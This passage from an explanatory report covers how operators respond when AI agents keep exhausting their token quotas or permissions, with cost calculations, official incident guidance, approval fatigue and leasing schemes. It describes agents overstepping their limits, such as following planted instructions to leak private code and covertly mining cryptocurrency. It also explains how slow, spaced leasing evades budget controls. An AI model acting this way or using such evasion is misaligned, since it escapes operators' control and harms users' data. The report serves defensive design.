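The first decision is close. If misuse started at 3% instead of 2%, with legitimate load at 79%, running would cost $870 and pausing $823. An operator who isn't sure of the starting shares to within a percentage point shouldn't rely on the calculation to settle it.

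Finding out the cause is worth more than choosing correctly between the two options. If the agent runs for the 15 minutes it takes the owner to identify the cause, and the operator then makes the right choice for the other 45, the expected cost of the hour is about $190, compared with $670 for letting the agent run without asking. Owners' answers aren't always reliable, but they would have to be very unreliable to wipe out that saving.

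Slowing the agent down helps only if legitimate work can tolerate the delay. If all costs vary linearly with speed, running at half speed costs $749, halfway between the cost of running at full speed and the cost of pausing. But if the reviews can wait until evening at no cost, half speed costs about $350, less than either running at full speed or pausing.

Irreversible actions can make pausing the cheaper choice because they raise the cost of misuse. If an intruder could destroy records, the $20,000 estimate for misuse is too low. At the starting shares, pausing becomes cheaper once an hour of misuse would cost more than $27,900. If it would cost $200,000, running has an expected cost of $4,270, while pausing still costs $828. An operator should therefore check whether the agent can delete data, make payments, send messages or publish anything before estimating probabilities in detail.

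An agent can also do irreversible harm when no intruder is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, describes a news report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and couldn't reverse the change.

Pausing can cause irreversible harm too. If an agent routes emergency calls, pausing it for an hour under legitimate load might cost $50,000. Even after six hours without new output, the expected cost would be about $13,050 for pausing and $1,950 for letting it run. The operator of such an agent should look for a response that keeps the service going, such as requiring approval for unusual actions or having people take over the calls before pausing it.

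### Alerts and hard stops

A hard stop automatically blocks further use, whereas an alert lets staff check whether anything is wrong without interrupting work. For this reason, AWS's *COST02-BP05 Implement cost controls* describes alerts as a common first step. Operators can enforce limits later, once they know what the work requires. For agents, AWS's newer advice on cutoffs is to check budgets before each call instead of sending alerts afterwards.

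The two recommendations suit different rates of loss. An alert limits the loss to the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone acts. The thief with the stolen Gemini key spent about $1,700 an hour, so if an alert had been sent at 11 p.m. and read at 7 a.m., about $13,700 in charges would have accumulated in between. The $50,000 loop lasted less than an hour, which left little time for anyone to respond. An alert based on billing data that lags by 24 to 48 hours, as AWS's does according to KodeKloud, would have missed the loop and much of the theft.

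AWS recommends separate caps for each cycle of the agent's loop, to catch a runaway loop; for each task, to catch an oversized one; and for each day, to catch heavy use that continues over many tasks. It also recommends slowing normal heavy traffic but stopping runaway sessions. This is sensible, but the operator has to tell the two apart, and an agent that stays at its daily cap may not look like either.

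A hard stop can also leave some charges running. Budget Controls for AWS emails customers at 80% of their budget and takes automatic action at 90%, but AWS warns that storage, networking and some other services may keep incurring charges after that. The tool's most drastic setting permanently deletes resources, and AWS recommends it only for test or development resources that are easy to recreate.

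For a critical service, an outage may do more harm than spending more on tokens. Suppose the code-review agent has used its daily quota by 3 p.m. and a developer submits an urgent security fix at 4 p.m. The agent can't review the fix until its quota resets at midnight.

Keeping a reserve for urgent reviews reduces the harm. If each review takes 580,000 tokens, the operator might stop ordinary reviews at 8 million tokens and keep 2 million for urgent ones. This allows at least three urgent reviews but cuts ordinary reviews from 17 to 13. If the operator releases the unused reserve in the evening, the agent can do the other four ordinary reviews before midnight. Software outside the agent has to decide which requests may use the reserve, ideally with a separate credential. Otherwise, a looping agent could use up the reserve by marking its own requests as urgent.

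### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice for organisations that build or deploy agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends monitoring that can respond to unusual patterns by raising an alert or pausing the agent, rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. It also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and keep some functions working if others fail.

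The agencies tell organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. This is more cautious than the cost calculation, which at the starting probabilities favours letting an agent run. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, where pausing seldom does much harm. If an agent already does critical work, the organisation can't assume that pausing it is the safe choice.

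The most detailed official advice on incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US government bodies NIST (technical standards), the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber-security). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order requires federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

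Under the practices, organisations should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, automate enforcement where possible, and build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. They should also use severity scores and hold regular drills. According to Inc. Russia, the response stage includes isolating affected systems, revoking credentials, rebuilding compromised environments and establishing the extent of the damage. Before restarting, an organisation should record its decision and the remaining risk it has accepted.

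NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They define a "control incident" as significant action by an agent that compromises the operator's controls without instruction from the operator or an attacker. This addresses a concern of Anthropic and Microsoft, which had both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

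The new definition is less useful when an agent is using all of its permissions or quota, because an operator has to know the cause before knowing whether the definition applies. ROME's cryptocurrency mining would probably count, unless something the agent read had told it to mine. Theft with a stolen key and actions prompted by planted instructions wouldn't count, and a loop that stays within the agent's limits probably wouldn't either. The BeyondTrust article makes a similar objection: investigators start with an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, not with the agent's intentions.

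The co-founder of another security vendor argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the monitoring practice covers the model, its software, the machine and the network but omits the accounts and credentials through which agents act. In its article, BeyondTrust considers identity the document's strongest subject. Both companies sell security products. Their views are compatible because the practices can ask for good credential management and still leave credentials off the list of things to monitor, an omission that matters to an operator worried about a stolen key.

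The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, also includes sample playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection and false memories planted in an agent. Each is written for a particular type of attack, so an operator would normally use it after finding evidence of that attack.

In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, tighter access controls and advance authorisation (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Separate Australian advice on attacks that use AI recommends automated responses that are pre-approved, narrow and reversible. Freezing one agent for 30 minutes under a pre-approved rule would meet all three conditions, but deleting its servers would not be reversible.

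### The first hour

If the agent can do serious irreversible harm, or is losing money faster than a pause would, the operator should contain it before investigating. Otherwise, the operator can follow the steps below in order, with quick checks before costly actions.

1. Rule out a faulty meter. The operator should compare the provider's count with the agent's own log. If the provider's count rises while the log stays flat, the meter may be wrong, but someone may also be using a stolen key. The provider's status page and the network addresses of recent requests can help distinguish the two. Refusals at a small fraction of the quota suggest that the provider is short of capacity.

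2. Identify the owner and the task. AWS recommends sending problems that follow a particular agent to the team that develops it, and problems with shared infrastructure to the operations team. It also recommends a written guide for each kind of anomaly, with the queries to run, the likely causes and immediate remedies. If nobody recognises the agent or its task within ten minutes or so, the operator should choose a stronger response.

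3. Check scope refusals and new destinations. These can show that the problem goes beyond heavy consumption. In the illustrative example, an agent that has produced nothing for six hours and has also contacted an unknown host costs about $9,600 to run for another hour and $400 to pause.

4. Choose the mildest response that bounds the loss. The operator should be able to state the most that the agent could still cost before the next decision. A lower rate limit bounds spending on tokens but not the damage from deletions. Read-only access prevents deletions but not the theft of data. If the operator can't put a bound on the loss, the response is too mild.

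5. Preserve the logs. This should start as soon as anyone suspects a problem, and finish before anyone restarts or terminates the agent. A template from the state of Virginia, the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, asks whoever reports an incident to save screenshots, logs and system states, and not to delete or change records. The logs should include the actions that the system refused. Keeping them for only a month may not be enough. TechRadar's contributor cites a case in which a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days.

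6. Set a deadline. The operator should write down when the temporary response ends, who will decide what happens next, and what happens if that person doesn't answer. Three hours of pausing at the starting probabilities cost about $2,500, so a pause that everyone forgets can cost more than the problem it was supposed to contain. For a code-review agent with no sign of misuse, the default might be to resume at half speed after an hour. If there is an unexplained new destination, the agent should stay frozen until someone has investigated it. Any permanent change to its limits can wait until the operator knows more about the cause.

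## Raising, keeping or narrowing the limit

Once the operator knows why an agent keeps reaching its limit, the cause usually settles which way the limit should move.

| Finding | Quota | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate work for a limited time | Raise until a set date | Lend what the task needs |
| Legitimate work that will continue | Raise after a trial | Have the owner review a permanent grant |
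| Malfunction | Keep, and repair the fault | Keep |
| Pressure | Keep, and split or shrink the task | Add the missing operation, if the task needs one |
| Misuse | Lower to what assigned work needs | Remove everything the task doesn't need |

Keeping the limit can also be right when the work is legitimate. If nobody minds getting a review a day late, an agent that uses its whole quota is just using what the operator paid for.

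Deciding how far to move the limit is harder. Under a tight limit, the agent keeps asking people for more, and they stop reading the requests. Under a loose one, heavy use no longer causes refusals, and an intruder can do more damage. If the code-review agent needs 6 million tokens a day and its quota rises from 10 million to 50 million, the amount an intruder can take each day without causing a refusal rises from 4 million to 44 million.

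### Approval fatigue

The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve, though the figure alone doesn't prove that people stopped paying attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they do reject some kinds of request. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

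Anthropic published these results to promote the classifier, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. It often detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for example because the user had approved a similar action before.

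Tired users also loosen the limits themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Hospitals have had similar trouble with human staff. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals that let 74% of staff override the system when it refused them access to a patient's record. Staff used the override in 17% of all record accesses, which was too many to check for misuse.

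### Budgets for people

Instead of making a yes-or-no decision, an organisation can put a price on access. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed pricing access to secret documents in risk tokens, with riskier access costing more. In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) suggested that employees buy and sell these tokens. They argue that limiting the number of tokens limits total damage even if individual prices are inaccurate. But the limit applies only to the number of tokens, and with inaccurate prices the same number could permit far more harm than the organisation intended. Molloy and colleagues also acknowledge that too small a budget could block necessary work and that employees might hoard tokens.

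Liu, Wang and Camp proposed giving each employee a fixed number of risk points, backed by penalties. Salim and colleagues designed a scheme in which each permission uses up part of an employee's budget, and permissions outside the employee's role use up more. A doctor can therefore open an unexpected record in an emergency, but nobody has enough budget to copy the whole database. Auditors with little time can start with the employees who have exhausted their budgets.

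These schemes rely partly on employees wanting to avoid an audit or a penalty. An agent has no such worry, so software outside the agent has to enforce its budget.

### Elastic least privilege

The leasing scheme from the first section, which Parkinson and colleagues call elastic least privilege, adapts these ideas to agents. It defines three levels of authority. The baseline is what an agent always holds, at no cost. The owner sets the envelope, which is the most the agent can obtain without a policy change. The organisation's security staff set the absolute ceiling, which rules out some operations entirely, such as deleting a repository, and also some combinations of operations.

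The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things outside. An agent with all three could follow a planted instruction to collect private data and publish it. The ceiling applies to all the access the agent has held since its session began, because an agent that has read a private file keeps the contents after giving up access.

Leases for anything above the baseline last at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and the agent returns to its baseline automatically when they expire. It can also give a permission back early. While it holds leases, it pays

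cost per minute = *s* × Σ *hw*

where the sum covers all current leases. The power *w* is 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor *h* rises with recent requests, so that ten in quick succession make the next one about 3.5 times as expensive. The factor *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three forbidden parts and 3 when it has two. No price buys the third.

In the example settings, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. A request outside the envelope or above the ceiling fails. If a request is within both but the budget couldn't support it for ten minutes, the system refers it to the owner. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its leases at once.

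In the first worked example, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It already reads public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it leases write access as well. Writing to a public repository counts as an outside channel, so *s* doubles and the cost rises to about 14 a minute. Six minutes later the agent has finished and gives both leases back, at a total cost of

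6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units. Most of the saving comes from returning the leases early, since an agent that took both at the start and returned them after 12 minutes would have used 144. But even the 240-unit plan leaves most of the budget unused, so the lower charge matters only if the agent takes it into account.

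In the second example, an agent follows a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It leases read access to one private repository a minute. With eight leases, it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute, and the budget doesn't cover a ninth. The owner receives a single referral that eventually lists 22 private repositories, although the agent's task was to summarise public issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight leases. It also tries twice to open a pull request on a public repository, and the absolute ceiling blocks both attempts.

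The budget stops this agent because it takes leases quickly and keeps them all. Under the same formula, an agent could lease one repository every five minutes and return each after a minute. Each lease would use at most about 9 units, and the budget would regain 25 before the next one. The agent could read all 48 private repositories in four hours without triggering a referral. The ceiling would still stop it from publishing them in a public repository, but not from sending them through an undeclared channel.

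Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend putting authority that could be misused irreversibly beyond the ceiling, or requiring approval for each use. Surapani and colleagues found that existing mechanisms don't limit the combined effect of permitted calls. Capping the number of different repositories an agent may read would also help, because it limits that effect.

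Both examples come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the mechanism visible, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against reading them as empirical results. A real system would also have to control every route by which the agent can act, including credentials stored inside its tools. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could deliberately use up the budget to block legitimate work.

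### Do agents respond to the price?

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of the idea. They ran eight models on the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios. In some runs, they added a label to each tool's description, for example "administer, cost 9/10". Agents could ignore the labels. Other runs included the least-privilege instruction that Yang and colleagues had tested, either in place of the labels or alongside them.

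Labels reduced the share of scenarios in which an agent used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one. The largest drop, 19.3 percentage points, was for Qwen3.5-397B, whose results are broken down below.

| Added to the prompt | Powerful tool before trying all narrow ones | Powerful tool after trying them all | Finished with narrow tools only | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
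| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

With labels alone, the agent mostly delayed using the powerful tool rather than avoiding it. In one scenario, it tried all three narrow tools, got a temporary error from each, and then chose the override. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, and the retry worked.

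Labels and instruction together raised the share of scenarios completed using only narrow tools on seven of the eight models. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, often called tools that didn't exist. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction worked better without the labels (for Claude, 30.0% without them and 20.0% with them). Operators should therefore test the combination on the model they use.

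Labels about response time did not reduce the use of powerful tools, so the privilege labels' content mattered, not just the extra text. But on two small models, privilege labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were random. Agents may therefore follow wrong labels too, and an attacker who can edit a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look low-privilege.

The true labels in this study perfectly separated narrow tools from powerful ones, which labels in practice won't always do. The study also had no budget to enforce, so it doesn't show how agents would behave under the full proposal.

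### When an agent keeps leasing the same permission

Under the rule of Parkinson and colleagues described in the first section, an agent that leases the same permission often enough triggers a review by its owner. The system checks the proposed baseline against the absolute ceiling and against a policy that can forbid an agent from permanently holding a permission that is acceptable for 20 minutes. The rule also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used.

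The review is necessary because frequent use is weak evidence that an agent even needs the permission. Without labels or the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 77.2% of scenarios, although a narrow one would have been enough every time. If the threshold were 60% of the last 20 tasks, such an agent could qualify for permanent authority it never needed.

An agent could also build up a record on purpose or because of a planted instruction. It wouldn't have to use the permission, because the rule counts leases. In the build-repair example, a minute of write access uses about 9 units of the budget, not counting any extra units for repeated requests, and the budget regains those 9 units in two minutes.

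To make this harder, an operator can count only leases that the agent used to produce finished work. The owner can also have a few tasks rerun on an isolated copy without the permission. If the tasks still finish, the agent didn't need the permission. Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing the owner's explanation on the system's records, not on the agent's account, which an injected instruction may control. Anthropic also hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

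An agent can end up with too many permissions even when each addition is reviewed carefully, because additions that are reasonable individually may be excessive together. Removing unused permissions only partly helps, since it misses those the agent uses habitually but doesn't need. The owner should periodically review the whole baseline as well as each addition.

### Fitting permissions to the task

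An operator can also choose permissions for each task before it starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small classifier to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company and reserved 100 of them for testing.

Noyan weighted permissions by risk and measured how much of the total each method removed. Restricting each department to its own permissions removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the score also rises when a method removes permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both methods in place, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should keep this share below 10% and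 reach a precision of 0.90, and no configuration met both criteria.

If the same rate held elsewhere, an owner with ten agents that each do 20 tasks a day would receive about 46 requests a day, enough to bring back approval fatigue. Elastic leases might help, since an agent could start with the predicted permissions and lease a missing one without asking anybody, as long as the envelope included it. Neither paper tests this combination.

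All the tasks in the evaluation were legitimate. Noyan warns that an attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much, so the description has to come from a trusted source.

Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions can also block legitimate work if they apply to everything an agent might use. When Noyan applied such rules to whole departments, 28 of 90 data-analysis tasks lost web access because the department could also read uploaded files, although no task needed both. He concludes that the rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission in a combination.

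### Changing a compute quota

Much of this reasoning also applies to compute, and quotas are easier to adjust because an operator can raise them by any amount. In an earlier example, the code-review agent received 6 million tokens of new work a day plus a single job of 70 million, and needed 17.5 days at its ceiling to catch up. With a quota of 16 million, it would need 7 days. A temporary increase lets the agent use the same number of tokens sooner. A permanent one would leave 10 million unused tokens a day after the first week, which a loop or a thief could use. The higher quota should therefore expire after a week unless the owner renews it.

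The increase should also depend on output. If the large job consists of ordinary reviews at 580,000 tokens each, the agent should finish about 83 reviews in the first three days, compared with 52 under the old quota. The operator could investigate if it finishes fewer than 67. A looping agent would fall well below that number. If review sizes vary as much as in the earlier examples, an agent working normally would also fall below it about 4% of the time, so the operator should investigate before withdrawing the increase.

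If demand has risen permanently, the new quota needs to be higher than average daily demand. An agent that needs 11 million tokens a day and gets exactly that will never catch up after an outage. With 13.75 million, it uses 80% of its quota on a normal day and can clear the backlog from a one-day outage in four days. However, a thief could use the spare 2.75 million tokens every day without causing refusals.

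Before raising a quota permanently, an owner might review any agent that has used up its quota on 15 of the last 20 days, and approve the increase only if a temporary one led to more finished work. Automatic increases would give more tokens to agents that waste them. If a quota grew by 20% after every month in which the agent used it up, the quota of an agent stuck in a loop would grow from 10 million tokens a day to 89 million in a year.

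Lowering a quota that an agent doesn't fully use limits how much a future fault or theft can cost. If an agent used at most 4 million tokens a day over three months, the operator might cut its daily quota from 10 million to 6 million. The three months should include the busiest part of the agent's cycle, such as the end of the financial year for an accounting agent. Some owners may waste tokens to protect their quotas, but they have less reason to if they can get the old quota back for a week on request.

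If a task is far too large for its quota, splitting it is often better than raising the limit. Suppose a nightly review of the whole codebase needs 50 million tokens and the quota is 10 million. The agent can review a fifth of the code each night and cover every file every five days.

Splitting a run can also save tokens, because an agent rereads its history at every call. In the earlier example of a growing history, one run of 40 calls used 1.96 million input tokens, while two runs of 20 calls each would together use 1.16 million. If the second run also carried a 10,000-token summary of the first at every call, the total would be 1.36 million.

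A split review may miss defects that involve files in different parts, so the operator should check whether the agent still finds as many confirmed defects as before. Splitting also must not let the agent bypass its permission limits. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, an agent shares its budget and session history with any agents it starts, so it can't divide a forbidden combination among them.
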